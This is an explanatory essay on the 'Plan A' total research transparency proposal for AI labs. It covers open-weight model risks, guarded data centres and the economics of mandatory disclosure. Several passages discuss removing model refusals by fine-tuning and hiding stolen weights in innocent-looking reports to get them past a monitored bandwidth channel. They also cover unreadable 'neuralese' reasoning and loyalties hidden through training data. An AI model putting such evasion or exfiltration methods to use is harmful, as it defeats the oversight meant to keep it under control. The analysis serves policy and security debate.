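# Total research transparency as a policy for limiting dangerous AI, and the problem of open-weight models

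## What would be published, what would stay secret, and why open-weight models matter

Total research transparency is a proposed rule that would require the companies building the most capable AI systems to show the public nearly all of their research as they do it, while keeping the trained models locked in guarded data centres. It is part of "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI. "Plan A" proposes a deal in which the United States and China would delay superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) until 2040.

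Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, summarized the policy in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* by saying that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". The weights would stay secret because someone needs them to run a model. But companies have already released the weights of many capable models for anyone to download, and newly published research might make those models stronger. How serious that is depends on how companies make models.

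### What goes into a model and what comes out

A developer needs an algorithm, code, data and compute to build a model. The algorithm is the layout of the network and the rule by which it learns. The code lets a machine run the algorithm. The data are the text, images and worked examples that the model learns from. Compute is computing power, which for a leading model means many thousands of specialised chips.

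Training produces a very long list of numbers called weights. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that when the model makes a mistake during training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After a great many adjustments, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, a fairly small program to run them and enough chips can use the model without the training data or the training code.

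The main training run builds a model from scratch using a huge body of data. According to the same report, developing a leading system this way now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning trains the finished weights a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. It can add a skill or change the model's tone, but it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

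Fine-tuning is one of several post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a finished model without repeating the main training run. Others connect the model to tools such as a web browser, or let it reason for longer before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. This shift matters for open-weight models because a technique that improves one company's finished model can in principle improve somebody else's.

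### Three things called openness

People use "open" for three different acts, and arguments about AI openness often slide from one to another.

A company can disclose quite a lot about safety, such as test results, incident reports and descriptions of its precautions, while keeping the underlying research secret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently compiled a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One of its researchers describes the process in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR sent the companies a questionnaire in which every question had to relate obviously to the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. This ruled out requests like "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, the companies could redact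 anything they wanted, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the full material.

A company can also publish the method, code, experiments and results of its research. Google researchers did this in 2017 with the transformer, the network design that most leading models now use. Their paper described the method but did not provide a trained model, so readers who wanted one still had to find the data and chips to train it.

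Finally, a company can release a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. The release usually leaves out the training data and much of the code, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the popular label "open source" overstates how much a developer has revealed. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) makes the same criticism from a scientific standpoint.

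The confusion over what "open" means is old. In an early email reproduced by Willison (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

Total research transparency would require AI companies to publish their research but keep their models' weights secret. An open-weight release does roughly the opposite, since the developer gives away the weights (the finished numbers that make up the model) and keeps back much of how it arrived at them. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the AI Futures Project supplement that sets out the rule, would also keep secret a significant part of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material. The public would get network architectures, training methods and alignment techniques (ways of making a model behave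 as intended), according to the summary that accompanies 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. As a METR researcher describes the rule, anyone could see whatever a company's researchers can see and run any experiment they can run.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterward, because people copy the file. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and that later safety fixes reach only users who choose to install them.

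Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August that defends open weights on the grounds that defenders against cyberattacks need strong models too. Even that letter acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Licences do not help much. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military projects anyway, as Özcan and colleagues recount. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, users posted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safety guardrails removed after OpenAI released the open-weight model in August 2025.

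A released model can become more dangerous years after its release, because people keep learning new ways to use and modify it. A fine-tuning method discovered in 2028 may well work on weights downloaded in 2026, as long as it suits that type of network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. This is surely right, but testers can only try the methods they know about.

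It also matters how capable the released models are when the rule takes effect. The Singapore document puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of six months to a year. Plan A would keep the weights of frontier models inside the data centres, which would presumably end new open releases at the frontier, but it could do nothing about the copies already in circulation. Each new release before the rule takes effect raises the capability of the models that would remain available.

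### One published method and three users

Suppose a company finds a better way to train models to do long tasks on a computer. The model writes its own practice problems and attempts each one many times. A program grades the attempts, and the company fine-tunes the model on the successful attempts. Under total research transparency, the code, the experiments (including the failed ones) and the results would become public almost immediately. The improved weights would stay secret, and perhaps some of the practice problems too.

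A rival company is in the best position to use a published method because it has its own strong unreleased model, a large stock of chips and staff who understand the code. It can apply the method to its own weights and skip the experiments that failed. The AI Futures Project sees this as a benefit. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that sharing "the core algorithms and the core recipes" would help other companies catch up and so work against an AI monopoly. The rival's research would also be public, so outsiders could see what it did with the method and could object.

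A government that keeps to the deal gains about as much as the rival company. The greater worry is a government that secretly runs an AI project in breach of the deal. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a Plan A author observes that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. A commenter there quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is the equivalent of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is far more than anyone needs to fine-tune an existing model. A covert project of that size could train a new model with the published method, or save time by starting from open weights.

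An individual with a few chips cannot repeat a main training run, but they can download an open-weight model and try the method on that. Small models are easy to run. In November 2026, Willison described running Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop. Training a model takes much more compute than running one, though, and the strongest open models are far larger. Tse and colleagues argue that the compute and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest ones concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. I would give that argument real weight if each user had to do the work separately, but they don't have to.

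 One capable group can modify a model and post the result, as the same authors note, and everyone else only has to download it.

How much the individual gains depends heavily on the type of discovery. If the company had published a new network architecture, the individual would have gained almost nothing, because using it requires a new main training run. If it had published a better way of connecting models to tools, the individual could have used it the same day with no training. Some progress consists mostly of large datasets, which the rule would partly keep secret. However, *AI 2040 transparency plan* would let the public request the written reasoning of the AI systems inside the research data centres. That reasoning is useful for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The concern about open-weight models is therefore about techniques that work on a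 finished model, can be published in full under the rule and need few chips.

### The objection and the claims it puts in doubt

The AI Futures Project argues that transparency would remove companies' reason to race for better algorithms. Better algorithms are now a company's main protection against competitors, but they would offer no protection if every competitor saw each discovery at once. The group accepts that algorithms will probably leak to covert projects as a result. Its main remedy is to reduce the number of new algorithms, through direct regulation and the weaker incentive to find them.

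A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, raised two objections under the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The first is that the proposal relies on the shaky assumption that new techniques will not make existing open-weight models excessively dangerous. The second is that it overstates the loss of incentive because it neglects first-mover advantage, the gain from being first that remains even when rivals can copy. For example, a company that ships a better product a few months early may win customers who then stay.

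The two parts of the objection make each other worse. If being first is still profitable, companies will keep looking for new techniques, and under the rule each one would immediately be available to everyone who has an open-weight model. There would be fewer new techniques to worry about if publication did end the race.

Another commenter replied that Romeo Dean, who discussed Plan A on the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, had already granted that the slowdown has to rest mainly on regulation, with transparency supporting it, which is close to the second half of the argument. The commenter took no view on open-weight models.

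For total research transparency to work as its authors hope, three claims need to hold:

1. Published techniques leave existing open-weight models below the danger level, meaning the point at which a model could give substantial help with mass harm, for example through biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The relevant evidence is experimental. Some studies measure how much a technique adds to a finished model, and in others researchers deliberately fine-tune open models for harmful tasks and see how far they get.
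2. Publication weakens the motive to race. Economic theory can say when compulsory disclosure should reduce research and when it should not. Other industries offer natural experiments, in which a change in the law forced firms to disclose or allowed them to keep secrets. The AI industry's own record shows how quickly rivals copied past advances and what the first company kept.
3. Governments can adopt the rule and enforce it. The evidence here comes from existing disclosure regimes, from the technology for monitoring data centres, and from the interests of those who would have to agree. The METR researcher thinks that under full transparency checking whether companies follow other safety rules would be almost trivial, since outsiders could simply look. Checking that a company has published everything is harder, because outsiders would be looking for research that they have never seen.

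## The 2026 proposal and its authors' own estimates

The AI Futures Project released "Plan A" on 9 July 2026. Its previous scenario, "AI 2027", imagined an uncontrolled race to superintelligence and was read by Vice President JD Vance (Axios, *First look*, 2026). "Plan A" is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo summarizes it in four principles: buy time, make AI research totally transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. The group estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Kokotajlo estimates that, even if it does, the risk of total catastrophe will be roughly 15%.

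The transparency rule has to be compatible with the rest of the deal. The United States and China would not trust each other, so each government would need to see how the other uses its chips. The weights would have to be protected from a hostile state's intelligence services. The public would have to keep its access to frontier models, because the authors think people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results.

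### Two kinds of data centre

AI companies would do their computing in two kinds of data centre. One kind would handle inference (using a trained model) for customers. These inference data centres would host chatbots, most AI agents and the models that steer robots, and would run only models on an approved list. Anyone could send them any request, but only the model's verified output could leave.

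Research data centres train new models and run experiments. The authors consider them much more dangerous than other data centres, because a company could use one to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce even better AI systems. Each research site would be a campus containing the data centres of several companies, which would still own and operate them. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that every company's activity is recorded in the logs.

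Where a model runs would depend on the work it does. AI systems that do AI research need direct access to the research chips, so they would stay on the research campus under strict controls. A model that helps build robots or chip-making equipment, or does research relevant to engineered pandemics, would run in an inference data centre that records everything it does. Ordinary chat and office work could go unrecorded, but only on models behind the frontier. Guards would physically carry the records of high-risk work, and some records of ordinary work, to the campus for safety researchers to study.

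### Three databases and a narrow channel

Everything that happens on a research campus would go into one of two internal databases. One of them, the opaque database, would hold the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes as it runs), some datasets and some hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how fast the model learns). No human could look at its contents directly. The METR researcher writing for Planned Obsolescence points out that this restriction would cover even the company's own researchers, who today can usually handle the weights of the models they work on.

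In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group's answer to a critic, one of the authors concedes that most of the training data, not just "some datasets", would sit in the opaque database, so outsiders could audit it fully only with the help of AI systems. Kokotajlo's phrase "everything but the model weights" therefore overstates how much the rule would make public.

The transparent internal database would hold the rest, including code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning. Only people physically inside the security boundary could read it directly. Everyone else would rely on a public database, which would record whatever crosses the boundary in either direction. An outsider could, for example, ask an AI to search the internal records and write a short report on one field of research, which would then go into the public database. Anything in the internal database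 could become public this way if somebody asked for it.

All of this would leave through a channel of about 1 megabyte per second. A continuous auction would decide who gets to use the channel. The winning bidder would choose what comes out but could not keep it private, because a copy of everything would go to a free online database.

Anyone could also buy computing time on a research campus, watch a training run's progress, run experiments on half-trained versions of a model and, according to Planned Obsolescence, fine-tune it. A buyer could presumably fine-tune a frontier model until it stopped refusing dangerous requests. The altered weights would stay on the campus and the logs would record the run. But a dangerous answer may be only a few pages long. The bandwidth limit would let that much text out in a fraction of a second, so the controls on the campus would have to catch it.

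### How long it would take to steal a model

The narrow channel relies on research files being much smaller than model weights. One megabyte holds about a million characters, the length of a long novel. If the code for a training run took up 50 megabytes, it would pass through the channel in under a minute. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes.

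The channel can carry about 31.5 terabytes a year, so a 2-terabyte file would take up the whole channel for about 23 days. However, the writer Scott Alexander, some of whose text went into "Plan A", says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that getting the weights out over the network "would take decades".

A much larger model could account for the difference. The full channel would carry about 630 terabytes in twenty years, so the model's file would have to be more than 300 times the size of the one above. Alexander is describing the AI systems of the 2030s, which may well be bigger than today's, but that would be a very large increase.

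He more likely assumes that a thief could use only a small fraction of the channel. Everything that leaves is public, and somebody would surely notice 23 days of unexplained numbers, so the thief would have to hide the weights inside reports that look innocent. Using 0.3% of the channel, or about 3 kilobytes per second, sending a 2-terabyte file would take roughly 20 years.

That estimate is fragile because the thief can shrink the file. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and the theft would then take 5 years instead of 20. If the thief could also hide ten times as much data in the same reports, it would take about six months. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that the group gives precise targets for verifying compute but no comparable figure for how much hidden information the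 monitored channels could carry. The commenter adds that the group acknowledges in a footnote to the plan that a cheat could conduct secret research through those channels. The commenter thinks it is feasible to work out an upper limit. Without one, the estimate of "decades" depends on a guess about how well a thief can hide data.

The limit also leaves other routes that need guarding. The research campus has to send new weights to the inference data centres, and the authors accept that this link needs high bandwidth because the files are large. People also come and go, and Astral Codex Ten describes guards searching them for USB drives.

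Stolen frontier weights may matter less to someone with an open-weight model than the outputs the channel would carry legally. Suppose a frontier model's written solution to a hard problem runs to 40 kilobytes. A hundred thousand such solutions make 4 gigabytes, which would pass through the channel in a little over an hour and could be used to train the open-weight model by distillation. The bandwidth limit would hardly slow the copying of these solutions, though it would greatly slow the theft of the weights.

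### Four ways to share the research

The AI Futures Project compared total research transparency with three alternatives.

| Option | Who sees the research | New training runs allowed? | Authors' guess of the share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone, almost at once | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a guarded site; others get redacted reports | Yes | About 47% |
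| Algorithmic security | Only people who stay inside the site | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale research to see | No | No estimate |

Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a physical boundary with the chips and go home from time to time. Weights would go out to the inference data centres, and reports would go out once both governments had approved them. The governments could redact the reports lightly or heavily, and very light redaction would come close to total transparency.

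Algorithmic security would stop the researchers and auditors from leaving or sending any information out. The authors expect this to be hard on the staff, and also to leave people outside with too little information to judge what was going on, so the world would have to trust the auditors inside.

A shutdown would ban AI research that uses large amounts of compute. Inspectors would count chips and visit sites, and nobody would need to read anyone else's code. The scenario includes such a shutdown for about six months in 2029.

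The authors think the choice among the options that allow research depends on whether one worries more about covert projects or bad regulation. They worry more about bad regulation, so they recommend total transparency. They are less sure whether research should continue at all. One of them wrote under the AI Futures Project's announcement that a long shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". Their main argument against a long shutdown is that the agreement to stop research would probably break down before anyone had solved the safety problem.

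Another commenter there thinks publication should not be encouraged, arguing that AI has advanced largely because researchers freely shared discoveries such as the transformer, and that a sufficiently efficient published algorithm could allow superhuman AI to run on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict publication by law and place American and Chinese officials permanently in each other's laboratories. Someone replied that both governments would then know the algorithm and either could use it in secret. This is a fair point about governments, but it applies less to private users of open-weight models, who would get the algorithm if companies published it but might never see it otherwise.

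### Where the leak figures come from

The AI Futures Project calls its leak figures very rough guesses and says that its members are not security experts. It starts by distinguishing algorithmic progress that a person can write down or memorise, such as a new network architecture, from progress that consists of large datasets, which are hard to carry off.

Total transparency would publish nearly all of the ideas, so the 67% presumably means that the authors think about two thirds of progress consists of ideas. Under filtered transparency, they expect researchers who regularly enter and leave the site to carry the ideas out in their heads and report most of the algorithms to their governments. Keeping everyone inside lowers their estimate to 14%.

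By these estimates, publishing everything adds 20 percentage points to what would leak under filtered transparency, while letting people go home adds 33 points to what would leak under algorithmic security. Much of the secrecy would therefore be lost even without publishing, which is a large part of the case for publishing. In a report on protecting algorithmic insights, the research organisation RAND writes that insights spread across code, documents, conversations and human expertise, which makes them "far harder to contain" than weights. This gives some independent support for the general direction of the group's estimates, but not for specific figures such as the 47% leakage under filtered transparency.

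For open-weight models, who receives the leaks matters more than the 20-point gap between the two estimates. Under filtered transparency, most of what leaks would go to governments, and only as fast as researchers change shifts and talk. Total transparency would release it to everyone almost at once. A criminal group with a downloaded model might get hardly any of the 47% estimated for filtered transparency, but could read all of the 67% estimated for total transparency. The estimates also have no timescale, and the authors ask for forecasts that include one.

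The percentages also don't separate discoveries that need a new training run from those that work on a finished model. A 14% leak that included one powerful fine-tuning method that needs little compute could do the public serious harm, while a 67% leak made up mostly of architectures for enormous new models might do none. The estimates help compare how much each option would give a covert project, which could train its own models, but they are not enough to determine how dangerous existing open-weight models would become.

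### What the authors hope to gain

The group favors total transparency mainly because it expects governments and companies to make better decisions as a result. To run the deal, officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to allow and which lines of research justify their risks. Without some sharing of information, the only experts with current knowledge of a frontier model would work for the company the officials are trying to regulate. Bringing in rival companies would help, because they have a strong incentive to report a competitor's recklessness, but all of them would still have an interest in resisting industry-wide rules. If the evidence were public, academics, courts and nonprofits could check a company's safety case, which is its argument that a model is safe enough to build or use.

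The next most important reason is to make abuses of power harder. A company or government could secretly train a model to favour its own interests, and the model might end up advising half the country. Outsiders could check a public record of each training step. However, a hidden loyalty could enter through the training data, most of which would be in the opaque database, so outsiders would depend on AI auditors to find it.

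More people could also work on alignment. Most researchers outside the leading companies cannot experiment on the latest models, but under the rule anyone with money for compute could. Cheating would also be riskier, because a company that disguised a forbidden training run could not predict who would analyse its logs or how. The authors think a small team of overworked government auditors would be easier to fool.

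Reducing the incentive to race is further down the authors' list. They describe it as a second layer of defence, behind the direct limits that the two governments would place on the pace of algorithmic progress. For example, they think a company would have little reason to develop "neuralese", a style of AI reasoning that humans cannot read, once rivals could copy it.

One episode in "Plan A" shows both the appeal of this arrangement and a problem with it. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills while people are using it. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents argue until they agree to one. Public scrutiny has worked as intended, but the early results were public before the ban, and "Plan A" concedes that they would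 greatly help any covert project. Anyone able to apply them to an open-weight model could also use them, even if regulators stopped companies from using the method on a research campus.

The authors acknowledge some problems with the proposal. A company that must publish everything may avoid research that makes it look bad, such as tests of how often its models misbehave. The leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the rule. The main drawback, in the authors' view, is that algorithms would be less secure than under the filtered options.

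A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement raises another objection to total transparency, that publication can't be reversed. Governments that started with filtered transparency could open up later if secrecy proved harmful, but they could not take back what companies had already published under total transparency. Because the leak estimates are so uncertain, this seems to me a better argument for starting with the filtered version than any of the percentages.

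### The ban on new open-weight models

Plan A would also ban further releases of advanced open-weight models. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objected that the group presents its plan as close to mandatory open source while calling for this ban. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the main benefit of open-source software is that users can inspect it, and that training code and data are much easier to inspect than weights, which are still largely uninterpretable.

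The reply also argues that releasing weights makes misuse easier. A bad actor with only the published code would have to pay for a whole training run to get a model that never refuses, while one with the weights could train the refusals out of a finished model using far less compute. Özcan and colleagues share the concern but propose a milder response, with tiers of openness that depend on a risk assessment of each model.

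The comparison makes sense for new models. If a company must reveal either its weights or its research, revealing the research leaves a bad actor with much more to pay for. But open-weight models already exist, and anyone who has one has already avoided the expense of training it. Altering a finished model is cheap, which makes it risky both to release new models and to publish new ways of altering them. The argument therefore supports the ban but doesn't answer the objection about older models.

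How much it supports that objection depends on what the alteration does. Removing refusals exposes abilities a model already has. Giving a model substantially new abilities is harder, and being able to remove refusals cheaply does not show that a model can be improved cheaply.

The claim about inspection is also open to dispute. One commenter on the reply would rather have the weights than the data and code when auditing a current model, since many of the best tools for looking inside a model need only the weights. Another argues that weights become more important as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, makes up more of training. The plan partly addresses these objections by letting outsiders run experiments on the campus. But activations would remain in the opaque database, so an outside researcher would see the result of an analysis without the underlying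 numbers.

A critic of the AI Futures Project dislikes the ban for a different reason. Without new open models, people would have to run advanced AI on machines that governments can monitor. The critic says the plan would reserve only 100,000 H100-equivalent chips worldwide for unrecorded use, compared with 100 billion for recorded use. An author replied that Plan A "would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and with much more unrecorded use. By "OK", the author meant better than any alternative proposed so far, which is a fairly low bar and does not imply that new open releases would be safe.

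The authors are also flexible about transparency. Under the reply to Krier, one of them wrote that total research transparency "is NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that looser versions would fit the plan. But in Planned Obsolescence, the METR researcher calls it "the beating heart of the setup". I think both descriptions can be right. The deal needs the two governments to see into each other's data centres, which filtered transparency would allow. Public access would mainly improve the rules they write.

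If published methods turn out to make open-weight models too dangerous, the authors could fall back on filtered transparency, though they would lose some of the public scrutiny they value most. Dropping the ban while keeping total transparency would be much riskier, because companies would be releasing stronger weights and publishing new ways to improve them at the same time. The authors made the two concessions in separate discussions, and combining them would be a mistake.

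### How much compute could a covert project hide?

The authors argue that a covert project would have too little compute to quickly exploit published algorithms, and one of them gave numbers under the AI Futures Project's announcement. In the relevant branch of the scenario, a Chinese covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalent chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The covert project would therefore have 0.25% of the world's compute, and the open research effort would have about 200 times as much as the covert project.

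Other estimates from the group and its associates are higher. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median of 1.5 million chips, which is three times as high. Astral Codex Ten says the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 3 million out of 200 million untraced. The estimates therefore span a sixfold range. Some of the difference may come from different dates and from how each estimate treats detection, but *Additional research for Plan A* also says that members of the team had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

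One commenter read the scenario as having the covert project reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to finish what an open race would have finished in one. The author replied that the project would have much less compute. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, a project with 200 times less would need 200 years to match one year of the open race. The scenario allows about 14 years from the pause in 2030. That would require progress to fall much more slowly than compute, or leaked algorithms and other advances to make up much of the difference.

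Suppose the time needed grows with the square root of the compute disadvantage. The square root of 200 is about 14, which matches the scenario's 14 years. With 1.5 million chips instead of 500,000, the disadvantage falls to about 67 and the time to about 8 years, so the project would finish around 2038, two years before the deal is due to end. This is a crude calculation and not the group's own model. It ignores the chance that someone finds the project, and another commenter points out that many of the project's chips might fail after about five years. But it shows that the safety of the plan's timetable could depend on how many chips are hidden.

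The author also expects that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring will give governments great confidence that no covert project exists. This would help only if the technology arrived before a covert project succeeded.

These estimates are useful mainly for showing which assumptions the plan depends on. The plan's designers made them, and they can't be checked against a past case of two powers hiding AI chips from each other, because there isn't one. The estimates also concern a race to superintelligence, and limiting covert compute would do little to protect anyone from a fine-tuned open-weight model.

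### More compute and fewer new algorithms

The authors' main remedy for leaks is for the countries in the deal to steer AI development so that most improvement comes from larger training runs. Inspectors can count chips, and governments can destroy them, whereas nobody can destroy an algorithm. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, the data centres built under it should be destroyed to return the world roughly to where it was before.

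Among algorithmic improvements, regulators would favour those that are hard for others to use, such as huge libraries of practice tasks, methods designed around particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale. This would help with open-weight models as well as covert projects, because someone with eight chips can't use a method that needs 100,000. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Even if that is right, the remaining 10% could include the post-training techniques that need little compute and matter most here.

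Some new algorithms would appear in any case. One author says it is probably impossible to solve alignment without some algorithmic progress. Much alignment work consists of finding better ways to train a finished model to behave as its developers want. The research the deal is meant to encourage would therefore produce some of the techniques that are easiest to try on an open-weight model, and companies would have to publish them.

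Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the remedy's extra compute "dry tinder", according to *Additional research for Plan A*. If the rules collapsed, companies could quickly turn a much larger stock of chips to the research that the deal had held back. The group's answer is to destroy the new data centres, but it also lists as worth studying an alternative that would limit compute and let algorithms advance. That alternative would leave companies with a smaller stock of chips, but combined with total transparency, it would also give holders of open-weight models more new techniques to try.

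Governments may not be able to hold algorithms back even if they want to. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper too vague for others to reproduce in full. American regulators hear complaints, but they have 200 staff and many other disputes. By the time they have spoken to their Indian counterparts, several rivals have worked out something similar and are scaling it up. The commenter doubts that regulation of this kind could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Any further slowdown would have to come from companies having less reason to look for new algorithms.

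## Economic theory of mandatory disclosure and the incentive to do research

Plan A predicts that companies will lose interest in new algorithms once they have to publish them, because the discoverer would pay the full cost of the research but share the benefit with everyone.

Their main example is neuralese, AI reasoning that humans cannot read. Today's models mostly reason in ordinary language, which lets researchers look for signs of a dangerous plan, and many want to keep it that way. But each company has a reason to investigate less readable reasoning, because it might work better and a rival might get there first. Under total research transparency, a company would see any serious attempt by a rival, so it could safely hold off on neuralese. If it pursued neuralese itself, it would give up a useful safety check for an advantage its competitors would soon share. Under filtered transparency,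 where mainly government auditors see the research, the group expects the incentive to return. A company that had already started might even try to persuade the government that neuralese was less dangerous than it looked.

In the example, companies are driven by both the fear of falling behind and the hope of getting ahead. Publication addresses the fear fairly well, since a company that can read its rivals' work is unlikely to be surprised by them. It does less to reduce the hope, because neuralese would probably require a new network architecture and therefore a new main training run. Rivals could need months to copy it, and the discoverer would have the better model in the meantime. However, the rule would shorten that lead by revealing experiments while they are still running, so rivals could start their own training before the discoverer finished.

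### A discovery worth 10 million dollars a month

Suppose a discovery earns a company 10 million dollars for each month that nobody else can use it, and nothing after that. If the company keeps it secret, rivals take 12 months to find it themselves, and the company earns 120 million. If the company has to publish, rivals need 3 months to put the method into practice, and the company earns 30 million. A project that costs 50 million is profitable under secrecy but would lose 20 million under disclosure, so the company drops it. A project that costs 20 million still makes a profit of 10 million under disclosure and goes ahead.

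The answer changes with the time rivals need to implement what they read:

| Months rivals need | Earnings (millions of dollars) | 20-million project | 50-million project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Dropped | Dropped |
| 1 | 10 | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3 | 30 | Goes ahead | Dropped |
| 6 | 60 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 12 | 120 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The cheaper project breaks even at two months and the more expensive one at five. In general, the company goes ahead if the monthly value of the discovery, multiplied by the number of exclusive months, is more than the research costs. Disclosure removes the incentive completely only if rivals can copy the discovery immediately.

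The value of the discovery matters as much as the delay. If it were worth 100 million dollars a month, three exclusive months would earn 300 million and pay for either project many times over. A company that believed it was close to superintelligence might value those three months far more. So the rule would probably do the least to deter companies when the stakes were highest, unless something else held them back.

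The projects still worth funding under mandatory disclosure tend to be the cheap ones. This may be a problem for open-weight models, because a fine-tuning method usually costs less to develop than a new architecture and is much easier to apply to a downloaded model. However, rivals can also copy a fine-tuning method faster, which reduces the profit from developing it. If copying took only a week, a company would earn about $2.5 million from the discovery, so a company seeking profit would fund the research only if it cost less than that. Some fine-tuning research is cheap enough to meet this condition, and university researchers and hobbyists do some of it without expecting a profit.

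### What rivals cannot copy

The calculation so far assumes that the company's advantage ends on the day its rivals catch up, which economists have long doubted. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, attribute the gain from being first to the pioneer's accumulated experience, its early claim on scarce resources and the cost to customers of switching to someone else. They also point out that followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and avoid its mistakes.

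To add switching costs to the model, suppose that during its three exclusive months the company wins customers who bring in 2 million dollars a month for the next two years. That adds 48 million to the 30 million it has already earned, and with a total of 78 million the 50-million project now goes ahead. Even 20 million of lasting profit would have been enough. A modest first-mover advantage can therefore undo much of the effect of disclosure, as the LessWrong commenter who raised the objection suspected, but not all of it. Companies would still drop a 100-million project under disclosure, while under secrecy it would earn 168 million and go ahead.

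Compute and data let a company profit from a published discovery regardless of who made it. Suppose a new method would raise the whole industry's profits by $200 million once every company had copied it. A company with half the industry's chips might collect $100 million of that, so it would fund a $50 million project even if rivals could copy the result instantly. A company with a tenth of the chips would collect only $20 million and would do better to wait for another company to fund it. Disclosure could therefore leave algorithmic research mostly to the companies with the most compute. But if competition forces companies to cut their prices, customers get most of the benefit, and even the largest company has less reason to fund the research.

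A company could also choose research that it would lose less by publishing. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that publication turns research into a public good, which everybody can use whether or not they paid for it, and that markets usually supply too little of such goods. The commenter expects companies either to cut their research sharply or to concentrate on discoveries that rivals can't exploit, such as ones that work only with the company's own data or hardware. One Plan A author welcomed the prospect of cuts, since the group wants progress to come from larger training runs anyway.

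The second effect would also help. Under Plan A, regulators are already meant to favour methods that outsiders can't easily use, and disclosure would give companies a commercial reason to prefer them too, though companies would still race each other for chips and data.

### When publication speeds research up

Researchers build on one another's results, so a published discovery can make the next one cheaper. This counteracts the loss of incentive. Suppose that reading other companies' work halves the cost of the 50-million-dollar project. The project now costs 25 million dollars, less than the 30 million it would earn under disclosure, so the company goes ahead. Any saving above 40% would have the same result. Because disclosure cuts earnings to a quarter in this example, costs would also have to fall to a quarter for companies to fund everything they fund under secrecy.

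Total progress can rise well before that point, because secrecy makes companies repeat one another's work. Suppose three companies each work in secret on the same four problems. They pay for twelve projects and make four different discoveries. Under disclosure they have less to gain, so they pay for only six projects, but they can see what the others are doing and choose six different problems. The industry then makes 50% more discoveries with half as many projects. If the companies had paid for only three projects, they would have made 25% fewer discoveries than under secrecy.

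Publication speeds up progress if the fraction of projects that companies still fund, multiplied by the factor by which different discoveries per project increase, is more than one. In the example, each project yields three times as many different discoveries as before, so progress speeds up if more than a third of the projects survive. The loss of incentive is more likely to outweigh the benefit of sharing when projects are expensive, stand alone and are easy to copy. The benefit of sharing is more likely to be larger when projects are cheap, build on one another and would otherwise overlap a great deal. Post-training research on finished models seems closer to the second case, which is a concern with open-weight models because publication could speed up progress in improving them.

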